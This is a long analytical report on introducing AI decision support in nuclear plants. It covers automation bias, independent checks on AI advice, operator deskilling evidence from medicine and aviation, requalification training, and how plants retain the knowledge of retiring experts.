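Operators could use a confidence level to decide when to check advice more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 67 of their students by labelling each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They accurately told the students that the program was right 90 per cent of the time when "highly" confident and 60 per cent when "somewhat" confident.

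The students used the confidence labels but gained nothing overall. With the fuller display, they rejected 75 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident but only 67 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "highly" confident. They also accepted correct advice less often when it had the lower label (89 against 93 per cent). Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw how an icing program's confidence changed were less prone to automation bias. But many of these pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

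*Engaging with AI* (2025) reported a more favourable result, with displayed confidence helping people follow correct advice and resist incorrect advice. A low confidence level is probably much more useful to an operator who can check the advice against the tank level than to one who has no other evidence.

A nuclear plant would also find it hard to show that the figures are accurate. If a program is right in 45 of 50 test cases labelled 90 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 78 to 97 per cent. Most of the test cases would come from a simulator, because real faults of any one type are rare.

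*An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* proposes adding a second AI model that examines how much each plant reading contributed to the first model's diagnosis and rates how trustworthy the diagnosis is. The second model might expose a diagnosis that rests on an unusual combination of readings. But if both models learned from the same simulated faults, both may fail on a fault that the simulator never produced. The proposal also aims to increase operators' trust, which would be harmful whenever the diagnosis is wrong.

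### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Operators who have seen the AI's diagnosis may look mainly for evidence that fits it. Designers can avoid this by asking operators to enter their own view before the AI's diagnosis is displayed. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this order can reduce over-reliance. It also warns that detailed explanations can keep operators focused on the AI's diagnosis, especially under time pressure.

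The crew can also compare the operator's answer with the AI's. Suppose the AI is right in 95 per cent of cases and the operator in 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 |

The AI makes 50 errors, and the operator's own diagnosis contradicts it in 40 of them. A crew that investigated every disagreement could therefore catch most of the errors. But in the 230 cases where only the AI or only the operator is right, the AI is right 190 times, or about 83 per cent. Operators will notice that they are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI, and may start accepting its advice without investigating.

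*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 medical imaging study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match the AI's suggestions. Operators could make the same mistake, so a plant would need a rule for when the crew and the AI disagree. For example, it could require the crew to find an instrument reading that fits only one of the two diagnoses before anyone acts.

Having operators form their own judgement before they see the software's advice takes time, so it would suit a slow leak better than the first minutes after a reactor trip. The software should still raise its alarm immediately and hold back only the diagnosis. The evidence for this measure comes from outside nuclear control rooms. In the NRC's Experiment 7, students had time on checking steps to look for themselves before seeing the automation's answer, but the researchers did not compare this with showing the answer immediately.

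### Peer checks need separate evidence

Nuclear crews already check each other's work. In peer checking, a second person confirms that an action is correct before the first person takes it. In independent verification, a second person separately checks the state of the equipment, usually after the action. Both practices could catch wrong AI advice, but only if the second person has evidence that did not come from the AI.

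Two operators who read the same AI output are not independent, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that 20 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses are persuasive, and that each operator accepts half of these. Each accepts only 5 per cent of the other wrong diagnoses. On average, one operator accepts

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

or 14 per cent of the errors. If the two operators' mistakes were independent, both would accept the same error in 0.14², or about 2 per cent of cases. But the persuasive diagnoses tend to mislead both of them, so the actual figure is

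0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.052

or about 5 per cent. The second check is still worth having, but it lets through more than twice as many errors as the crew would expect.

Three-way communication confirms only that the supervisor heard the operator correctly, so a wrong diagnosis can pass through it unnoticed. It would be better for one operator to work from the panels without seeing the AI's diagnosis while another reads it, and for the supervisor to compare their conclusions. The operator at the panels should also use different instruments from the AI where possible, since a failed flow meter would give both the same wrong reading.

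This arrangement keeps one person away from information that could help, and a small crew may not be able to spare anyone during an emergency. It is most practical for slow faults and for actions that are hard to reverse. The case for it is based on the logic of independent checks rather than on trials of licensed crews using AI advice.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much work the machine does while the plant is running, for example when operators are overloaded or start to perform badly. NuHF-Claw, a recent version, restricts an AI agent when it predicts a high risk of operator error. Adaptive automation can also return work to people who have too little to do. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes detected more automation failures afterwards.

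The NRC's review *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, although there was less research on this. Much of the research comes from aviation and the control of uncrewed vehicles, so the results may not hold for reactor crews.

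The system's behavior also has to suit a crew. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems worked better when they followed the etiquette of human crew members. For instance, a considerate colleague would not interrupt an operator reading back an instruction unless the matter was urgent.

Changing the level of automation can cause errors. Suppose a system normally uses management by consent but switches to management by exception when the crew is busy. A proposal the operator ignores will then go ahead instead of being blocked, and the switch happens when the operator is least likely to notice it. O'Hara and Higgins found few guidelines for designing or reviewing such systems.

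Bye suggests keeping operators alert with an AI system that gives good and bad advice at random, which he calls a "wild idea". Operators would then have to examine every recommendation. But they might also reject good advice during a real fault, and any bad advice they missed could damage the plant. Simulator training with planned failures would give them similar practice without that danger.

### Finding unsafe interactions before building a tool

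A better display cannot help if information never reaches the person who needs it. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory therefore analyse how people, departments and software influence each other before anyone builds a tool. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to information automation, which selects plant information and delivers it to the staff doing a particular job.

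System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as damage to a pump. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each control action in the diagram, they ask whether it could do harm if someone omitted it, took it when it was not needed, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too early or too late. Finally, they work out how each of these failures could happen.

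Suppose an AI tool recommends which maintenance can wait, and an engineer agrees to postpone a pump inspection. The decision may be reasonable, but control room operators who are not told of it will assume the pump was inspected. When its vibration reading rises, they may blame the sensor. A clearer explanation on the engineer's screen would not prevent this mistake. STPA could reveal the missing communication in advance, because the diagram would have no line from the engineer to the control room.

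Joe and colleagues analysed a generic preventive maintenance system and found that their diagram of it lacked communication links between important parts of the organisation at the same level. They derived six constraints on the whole system and 27 design requirements, which they expect to revise.

They also used a related method to investigate why someone unintentionally started an emergency diesel generator at a partner's plant. Perceived schedule pressure had exposed weak coordination within and between departments. An AI tool that speeds up one department's work could worsen such a weakness if the others cannot keep up.

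STPA depends on the analysts' diagram, so it can miss an interaction that none of them thought to include. STPA also does not measure how often operators would accept a wrong diagnosis. To measure this, a plant would have to give crews both right and wrong advice in a realistic simulator. Skraaning and colleagues likewise concluded that no known method of analysis could replace realistic testing of transparency designs.

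## Do operators lose skill when AI takes over part of their work?

Pilots who rarely fly by hand do it less well, and one study suggests that doctors became worse at finding growths in the bowel after working with AI. It is uncertain whether reactor operators would lose skill in the same way. The simulator experiments in Idaho, Florida and Halden observed people for hours or days, which is too short to show the effects of years of AI advice.

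People use "deskilling" for three different effects. Suppose operators can confirm a leak in the letdown line by checking the level in the holding tank. An experienced operator may forget this check after years of relying on software for the diagnosis. A newcomer who has always had the software may never learn it. Another operator may know the check but skip it whenever the software is running, which is closer to complacency than to lost skill. A plant can tell these cases apart by testing people with the software switched off.

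| | Test before the software arrived | Test now, without the software | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has forgotten the check | Passed | Fails | Regular practice without the software |
| Operator never learned it | Not taken | Fails | Initial training without the software |
| Operator knows it but does not use it | Passed | Passes | A different display or different working rules |

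### The case for leaving manual steps

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, an engineer explained why his team had left manual steps in the automatic sequences of a digital control system for a US nuclear plant. According to a summary in AInauten News' *AI Efficiency Could Cost Us the Next Generation of Experts* (2026), he argued that operators who only supervise automation gradually lose their feel for the plant and their understanding of how it works. Automation also tends to hand back control in situations it can't handle, so these operators have to take over in the hardest cases. Bainbridge argued much the same in 1983, but the essay also applies the idea to office work with AI.

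People in other fields also make the argument about beginners. A contributor to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, observes that running reservoir simulations is repetitive but teaches young engineers to notice false or missing data. A July 2026 Brookings essay argues that AI makes people so productive partly because those now directing it built their expertise before it existed. If that is right, a plant could get good results from AI for years before anyone noticed that its newer staff could not check the AI's output.

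These are arguments from experience, and the summary of the Spectrum essay gives no measurements of whether manual steps preserved operators' skill. Manual steps would preserve skill only if operators performed them often enough. Suppose a manual step is part of reactor start-up, the plant starts up only after refuelling every 18 months, and any of five crews may be on shift. Each crew would then perform the step about once every seven and a half years. Manual steps therefore make more sense in sequences that operators run every week, while practice for rare sequences has to come from a simulator.

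### Doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the day, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

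| Period | AI | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI. At their earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

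The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. The suspension allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, which Budzyń and colleagues could not check because they had no record of how long each examination took. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand also tended to show the largest falls, which could partly reflect an unusually good period followed by an ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

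Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. Each of the 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people would hardly change over a few months. They make this argument to rule out a general trend over time, but it also counts against rapid forgetting. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result had surprised him and that he also suspected over-reliance (Rogelberg, 2025). If so, the doctors kept their skill but applied it less when the AI was off.

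According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial of October 2025, however, doctors in a longer study by Okumura and colleagues did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 examinations, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients at the outset improved, while the others stayed about the same. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and none of the doctors were beginners. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, although Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced ones.

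Neither study settles whether AI erodes skill, but the Polish figures show how a plant could misjudge its own tool. If the clinics had compared only examinations with the AI on and off after its introduction, they would have seen a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the rate before the AI was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. A plant that first tests its crews a year after installing decision support could make the same mistake, so it needs to test them before installation.

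### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airlines have faced this problem for longer, because their pilots have relied on autopilots for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

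A larger study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann in 2016 did find weaker manual control among long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots. When 126 pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, the long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of automation, but it suggests that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

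Casner and colleagues' result is the more worrying one for decision support, which takes over much of the thinking and leaves the manual work to the operator. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues also found that people who stopped practising lost mental skills faster than physical ones. An operator might therefore handle a feedwater valve as well as ever but take much longer to work out why the water level is falling.

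### Newcomers who learn with the tool

A randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic is more relevant to people who have never worked without automation than evidence from experienced doctors and pilots. As Scientific American reported, the researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and some also had an AI assistant. The task required a programming library that was new to them. According to Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who ran the trial, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The assistant did not make them significantly faster.

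The engineers who used the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it do the work. But they chose how to use it, so keener learners may have learned more and also asked more questions. The trial also covered only one session, whereas a trainee at a plant has months to catch up and an instructor who may notice gaps in their knowledge.

Newcomers can also lose the chance to learn from colleagues. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn alongside new technology, found that trainee surgeons got much less practice when a robot allowed the senior surgeon to operate without their help. He told Communications of the ACM that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can harm younger ones who benefit from working with experts. In a plant office, an engineer who once had a junior colleague write the first draft of an equipment assessment may now have the software write it. This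 saves the engineer time, but the junior colleague can lose practice even though nobody decided to stop the training.

### How well does requalification protect the control room?

Operators already use the simulator to learn and maintain skills for events they almost never meet on shift. Most will never face a large pipe break at their plant, for example. Because their practice for such events comes from the simulator, handing part of their shift work to AI does not reduce it.

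US rules require this training to continue throughout an operator's career. Under 10 CFR 55.59, each licensed operator must complete consecutive requalification programmes of at most 24 months each, pass a comprehensive written examination and pass an operating test every year (FindLaw). An operator who has not met these requirements cannot renew the licence (eCFR). Simulator training became part of the rule in 1987 (Federal Register, 1994). NRC inspectors generally review each plant's requalification programme every other year (NRC, *Oversight Program*). The NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, in Part 53, also limit a programme to 24 months.

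The colonoscopy doctors had no comparable yearly test in a simulator, which is a good reason to expect reactor crews to retain their skills better. But requalification will reveal a loss of skill only if crews do some of it without the AI. The IAEA recommends keeping simulators up to date with design changes at the plant, so a plant that installs a diagnostic program in the control room should install it in the simulator too. Unless an instructor switches the program off, crews will then practise and take their tests with it running, and they could pass every year while their own ability to diagnose faults declines.

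Simulator training also preserves some skills better than others. Instructors have good reason to concentrate on serious accidents, whereas operators learn much about small faults, such as a drifting sensor or a slow leak, during their shifts. A program like PRO-AID detects these small faults early, so operators would lose the most everyday practice in dealing with them.

Engineering and maintenance offices, which AI has reached first, have less protection against skill loss. Another federal rule, 10 CFR 50.120 (FindLaw), requires plants to run systematic training for non-licensed operators, electrical and mechanical maintenance staff and several other groups, including engineering support staff. But these people do not have to pass an annual operating test to keep a federal licence, and no simulator reproduces the work of assessing condition reports.

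A plant could test its office staff using its own records. For example, it could give an engineer 40 old condition reports with known outcomes and ask, with the AI tool switched off, which ones needed urgent action. Repeating the test every year with different reports would show whether experienced engineers were losing their judgement and whether newcomers were developing it.

### Practising with missing, wrong and late advice

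Operators who work with decision support also need to practise with its failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process control task. Some experienced failures of the aid during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. But they still did not check everything they should have, and some participants in the experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

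For a licensed crew, an instructor could build three scenarios around the letdown line.

* **Missing advice.** The line leaks, but the diagnostic program displays nothing. The instructor records how long the crew take to notice the falling flow.
* **Wrong advice.** The flow meter fails, and the program reports a leak. The instructor records whether the crew look at the holding tank before they isolate the line.
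* **Late advice.** The line is blocked, but the crew have already decided that it is leaking when the program gives the right answer. The instructor records whether they reconsider.

Late advice can also be wrong because the plant has changed since the program took its readings. Crews should therefore learn to check the time of the data as well as the diagnosis.

Instructors would have to mix these scenarios with many in which the advice is right. A crew that meets a failure in every session will learn that the program is unreliable in the simulator, and may then distrust it in the plant or assume it fails only in training. If the instructor does not say in advance which scenarios contain a failure, the crew has to judge each piece of advice on the evidence.

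A test with the program switched off measures whether the crew can find the fault on their own. The instructor would record when they first noticed a change, which instruments they consulted, what cause they gave and how long they took to choose the right procedure. But crew members who can see that the program is off will be on guard, so only the scenarios with bad advice show whether they use that ability when the program is running.

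A single plant would struggle to detect a moderate decline. Suppose crews correctly diagnosed 90 per cent of test faults before the plant installed the program and 80 per cent two years later. A standard comparison would need about 200 diagnoses on each occasion to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop. Six crews diagnosing four faults each would provide only 24. Plants with the same software could pool their results, and plants that had not yet installed it could serve as the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Recording how long each diagnosis took would also help, because crews may slow down well before they start to give wrong answers.

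### If AI writes the scenarios and assesses the trainees

Training of this kind needs many scenarios, and instructors have limited time to write them. An agreement that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions announced in August 2026 could help. Nuclearn says the plan is for instructors to describe a scenario in ordinary language and for AI to produce it for GSE's simulators. The AI would also summarise a crew's performance after each session, adapt quizzes to the trainee's results and explain the plant's physics during training. GSE's chief executive, Ravi Khanna, promised that training would remain validated, repeatable and traceable. The announcement contains no trial results.

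The main benefit would be variety. Instructors could create ten versions of the letdown leak, with different leak sizes and failed instruments, so that crews could not recognise the scenario from last year. Adaptive quizzes could spend more time on each trainee's weak subjects. An automatic summary could record every screen a crew opened, including those that an instructor watching several people at once could easily miss.

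The risk is greater because Nuclearn also plans to build decision support for operators, with access to simulators and their data. If the same model writes the training scenarios and advises the crew, it may overlook the same combination of faults in both roles, giving wrong advice about it in the plant and never including it in training. The crew would then have no practice in the case where they most need to disagree with the software. Instructors should therefore write at least the scenarios in which the software's advice fails themselves, or take them from real events, and keep some of them out of the data that developers use to build the tool.

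Automatic assessment could also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one crew accepts a diagnosis in 20 seconds and another spends three minutes comparing it with the tank level. If the diagnosis is right, a summary based on response times will rate the first crew higher, although the second did what plant managers want. Simulator logs leave out much of what instructors look for, such as whether a supervisor ignores a colleague's doubts. Instructors should therefore write down their own judgement before they read the summary.

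Adaptive quizzes make it harder to tell whether operators are losing skill. If each trainee gets different questions every year, a steady score may mean that the trainee has retained the knowledge or that the questions have become easier. To measure decline, a plant needs some fixed questions and scenarios of known difficulty that trainees have not seen before.

Instructors could lose skill as well. Many learn what makes a scenario hard by writing scenarios that turn out too easy or that crews misread. New instructors who only approve AI-written scenarios would miss that experience, yet they would be responsible for noticing badly designed ones.

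## What knowledge does a plant lose when experienced people leave?

Even if its staff keep all their skills, a plant can lose knowledge when experienced people retire or take other jobs. They take with them tacit knowledge, such as which pump noises are harmless, and often the reasons behind old decisions. Those reasons are easy to lose because staff can follow a procedure for decades without knowing them.

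In a hypothetical plant, the start-up procedure tells operators to wait ten minutes between opening two steam valves. An engineer added the step in 1988, after steam met cold water in the pipe and the pressure surge cracked a support. She wrote down the wait but not the reason. In 2026 another engineer, trying to shorten the start-up, sees no purpose in the step and removes it. Operators could follow the procedure without knowing the reason for the wait, but the second engineer needed it to judge whether the change was safe.

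### Old plants and ageing staff

Nuclear plants often outlast the careers of the people who designed and built them. More than two-thirds of the world's operating reactors are over 30 years old, and nearly 200 have permission for long-term operation, according to Energy Central's *Enabling Safe, Cost‑Effective Long‑Term Operation of the Global Nuclear Fleet*. An engineer who was 35 when a reactor started up in 1985 would now be 76.

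Many of the people who run the plants today are also close to retirement. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in December 2025 that 1.7 nuclear workers were approaching retirement for every young worker entering, compared with 1.2 across the whole economy. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) cites a projection that US plants must hire and train about 4,000 people a year until 2050 just to maintain the present fleet's workforce. That is about 6 per cent a year of the 67,900 nuclear workers the US Department of Energy counted in 2024. The share of plant staff is higher, because the total includes fuel production workers.

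These figures are headcounts, and a plant can fill every vacancy and still lose knowledge. It can also lose knowledge that someone has written down. IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, a 2017 guide, warns that storage media fail and that plants may no longer have the equipment or software to read old files.

### How the IAEA approaches the problem

An IAEA safety standard requires nuclear organisations to manage their knowledge as a resource, according to *A Nuclear Knowledge Management Course for University Master's Level Programmes* (IAEA, 2023). In practice, a plant has to identify its critical knowledge, assess the risk of losing it, capture it, pass it on and check that people use it.

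The 2017 guide begins with a map of competences. Managers list the skills each plant process requires, then compare the number of people needed with the number available. In the guide's example, a simulator unit needs three people who know instrumentation and control but has none. It has the two turbine specialists it needs, but one will soon move to another job.

Capturing knowledge and passing it on are separate tasks. The IAEA points out that mentoring transfers knowledge directly between people but leaves no lasting record. A recorded interview preserves knowledge but doesn't pass it on if nobody watches it.

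Plants seem to find it hardest to check whether knowledge retention has worked. The guide suggests counting interviews, experience reports and visits to the knowledge database, and lists completing more than 80 per cent of retention plans as a possible criterion of success. These all measure activity, so a plant could meet the 80 per cent target even if none of the successors could do the work.

An audit of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public power company with three nuclear plants, found a similar weakness. TVA had estimated a 70 per cent probability of failing to secure the workforce it needed, at a cost of $300 million. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Risk Mitigation Actions to Support Workforce Readiness and Availability* (2026) reports that TVA had completed 13 of its 14 planned actions to reduce this risk but was not effectively measuring whether they worked. Both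 estimates were unchanged after the first 11. The audit covered labour supply across the company, not nuclear knowledge in particular, but TVA also devised the best-known method for assessing the risk of knowledge loss.

### Scoring the risk

The Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) nuclear division introduced its method for retaining critical knowledge in 2002. About 35 per cent of its staff had retired within six years, and another 35 per cent would be eligible within five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006). The company asks employees when they plan to retire. According to TVA's *Knowledge Retention*, about 80 per cent complete the voluntary questionnaire, and employees increasingly understand that the company does not use their answers to make decisions about individuals.

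In the version the IAEA adopted, each employee gets a score from 1 to 5 for how soon they are likely to leave. The manager gives a second score for how critical that employee's knowledge is and how hard it would be to replace.

| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge needed in the post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
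| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but partly documented or available at other sites; 2–4 years of training |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or known to others on site; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by current procedures; less than 1 year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; recruits need little extra training |

Multiplying the two scores gives a result between 1 and 25. A result of 20 or more calls for immediate action, including a plan to retain the knowledge. A result of 16 to 19 calls for a staffing plan, and at 10 to 15 managers need to look ahead to how the plant will fill the post. Below 10, they only need to recognise what the post involves and decide whether to replace the person.

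The guide includes a sample plan from 2004 for a mechanical engineer at TVA's Sequoyah plant. He scored 5 because he was about to leave and 4 because he knew pipe-analysis software that only Sequoyah used, and multiplying the two scores gave a total of 20. A graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need around two years to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan named a successor and a backup, arranged training, and asked the engineer to assemble a reference library before he left.

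Very different posts can have the same total, such as those of a records clerk who retires this year and a 45-year-old engineer who is the only person who understands the settings of the reactor protection system.

| Post | Departure | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Protection system engineer | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The clerk and the engineer both fall in the lowest band. The plant can replace the clerk in about a month, but replacing the engineer might take four years. If the engineer has a 5 per cent chance of leaving unexpectedly in any year, the expected gap from one year's risk is 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 months, more than twice the clerk's. Over five years, the chance of losing the engineer is about 23 per cent. A month without the engineer would also matter far more than a month without the clerk.

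The IAEA has a separate rule for this case, under which anyone who scores 5 for knowledge should have a retention plan, whatever their total score. A plant that sorts its staff only by total score will miss these people.

A plant that relies on the total can also act too late. A post that scores 4 for knowledge takes two to four years to learn, but its total reaches 20 only when the person is due to leave this year or next. The staffing plan required at 16 starts only about a year earlier.

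Scoring people individually can also miss knowledge that several people share. If two engineers are the only people who understand an old control system, each might score 3 for knowledge because the other also has it. If both retire this year, each has a total of 15 and neither gets a retention plan, although the plant is about to lose the knowledge altogether. The competence map should reveal this, since it shows how many people will remain.

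Managers' ratings are another source of error. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable. At TVA, plant managers worried about losing a systems engineer called Ron, until a closer look showed that two or three others knew each of his systems nearly as well. The South Ukraine plant concluded that it should score the post and the person separately, because some jobs are critical whoever holds them and some people in ordinary jobs also have critical knowledge.

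Despite these faults, the method can reduce the problem to a manageable size. Palo Verde in Arizona assessed 2,254 employees in 2013 and rated 20 of them, less than 1 per cent, as high risk. The number rated high risk had risen from 10 in 2009 to 36 in 2010 although the workforce had shrunk slightly, so the ratings may depend heavily on how managers apply them. Kozloduy in Bulgaria, which uses its own formula, checked 225 people and found that 58 needed some action, five of them urgently.

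The South Ukraine plant found a greater need to preserve knowledge in technical support departments than among operators, who had clear procedures, systematic training and colleagues who could replace them. In the instrumentation and electrical departments, it identified 28 key experts among 1,170 staff. The Kozloduy plant also found high risks in equipment maintenance and radiation protection, and among middle managers. Retirements therefore threaten knowledge most in departments that also have less protection against loss of skill than the control room.

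### Learning from the expert before they leave

Interviews are the usual way to start. The IAEA guide suggests asking what the person had to learn the hard way, what they would tell a successor if they had only one day, and which sounds or readings seem to indicate a problem but are routine. Such questions work well for identifying contacts, document locations and past errors, but less well for decisions the expert makes without noticing.

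Experts can leave out much of a procedure when they teach it. In a 2014 study by Maura Sullivan and colleagues, three surgeons taught an emergency procedure for opening the airway, and the researchers compared what they said with a full list of its steps. On average, the surgeons omitted 73 per cent of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted. Structured questions raised this to 66 per cent, which still left out a third of the steps.

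An expert can also think aloud while working through a real case. A plant could give a maintenance engineer an old condition report and that day's readings, then ask what he looks at first, what he suspects and what would change his mind. This captures the cues behind a judgement and the order in which he uses them. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked neonatal intensive care nurses to go through past cases in detail. The nurses described signs of infection that were then missing from the medical literature. But talking may change how the expert works, and fast or physical skills are hard to describe while performing them.

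A concept map is a diagram in which labelled lines connect ideas. For example, a line labelled "raises" might connect "blocked filter" to "pump pressure". The map captures how an expert thinks the parts of a system affect each other, and the expert can correct it on the spot. Robert Hoffman and colleagues compared several methods with US Navy weather forecasters and found concept mapping at least as efficient as the others for describing what the forecasters knew. The comparison was about collecting knowledge, so it does not show that a newcomer can learn the job from the map.

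Mentoring and overlap, in which the old and new holders of a post work side by side, can pass on knowledge that neither person puts into words. The successor sees when the expert stops to check something and can ask why. But an overlap is of little use for rare events. If a plant refuels every 18 months, a six-month overlap that begins at a random time has about a one in three chance of including the start of an outage. For a fault that occurs once in ten years, the chance is about 5 per cent. Managers can time the overlap to include an outage, but they need old cases or the simulator to teach successors about the rare fault.

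Experts may also have reasons to withhold what they know. The IAEA lists the fear of losing status or a job, and the belief that knowledge is personal property. An interview in the expert's last week is a poor time to discover this reluctance, because the expert then has little to gain from helping.

Other organisations can supply some of what a plant loses. For example, two European radioactive waste programmes involve almost 1,200 experts (Carbol, Belmans and colleagues, 2026, in *Nuclear knowledge management and human resources development*, the proceedings of a 2024 IAEA conference). Networks like these can preserve general expertise, but their members would not know why one plant added a ten-minute wait to its start-up procedure.

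Some evidence suggests that carefully eliciting experts' knowledge improves training. In a 2013 meta-analysis by Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon, people whose training drew on detailed analysis of experts' thinking outperformed those with other training by about 0.9 standard deviations on average. Evidence from nuclear plants is weaker. The IAEA's case studies report numbers of experts and plans but do not compare how successors performed with and without these methods. Palo Verde improved to an "excellent" industry rating between 2008 and 2013 and partly credits its knowledge programme, but there was no comparison plant, so other improvements could explain the change.

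### Can a plant write everything down?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. If he was right, some know-how will disappear when the last person who practises it leaves, however many interviews the plant conducts. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s among laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one.

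In a similar case at TVA, a foreman named Byron judged whether feedwater pipes had corroded inside by tapping them with a particular wrench and listening. Written instructions could specify the wrench and where to tap, but a reader could hardly learn to recognise the sound from them.

One reply is that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be put into words. Someone could have given the reason for the ten-minute wait in one sentence. Collins himself later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: things people could explain but haven't, physical skills, and habits people acquire by belonging to a group. Interviews can recover much of the first kind. The other two require practice alongside someone who has the skill. TVA did both with Byron, who coached several colleagues and demonstrated his tests on video.

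A plant can also remove the need for a skill. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) suggests replacing old equipment that only one person can repair, and an ultrasonic gauge can measure the thickness of a pipe wall without a trained ear. The plant could also use the gauge to test whether Byron's method works, since TVA does not report how often he was right. His successor could judge 20 pipes by ear before anyone measured them. If half were corroded, someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

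Neither writing nor practice can preserve a fact that nobody knew. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the country's nuclear weapons agency had lost the ability to make a warhead material called Fogbank, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. According to a later account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers rebuilt the historical process, but the material was still faulty. They found that the original product had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have mentioned its importance in an exit interview. Samples of the old material and records of its ingredients gave later engineers a chance to discover it, which is a reason for plants to keep raw measurements and old parts as well as explanations.

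## Can AI assistants preserve a plant's knowledge and pass it on?

AI assistants can search millions of pages in seconds and answer questions in ordinary language, so they can recover written knowledge that a plant's staff have lost track of. They cannot supply knowledge that was never written down, and their developers have published little about how often the answers are wrong.

Maureen Zawalick of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns Diablo Canyon, estimated that the plant's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures by hand, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). That is the working time of about eight people. She compared the plant's new search tool to a "copilot" rather than a "decision-maker".

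### One question about a failing pump

These assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a collection of documents and a language model answers from them. Suppose cooling water pump 2B has begun to vibrate, and an engineer who joined the plant last year types, "Why does pump 2B vibrate after it starts, and what fixed it before?"

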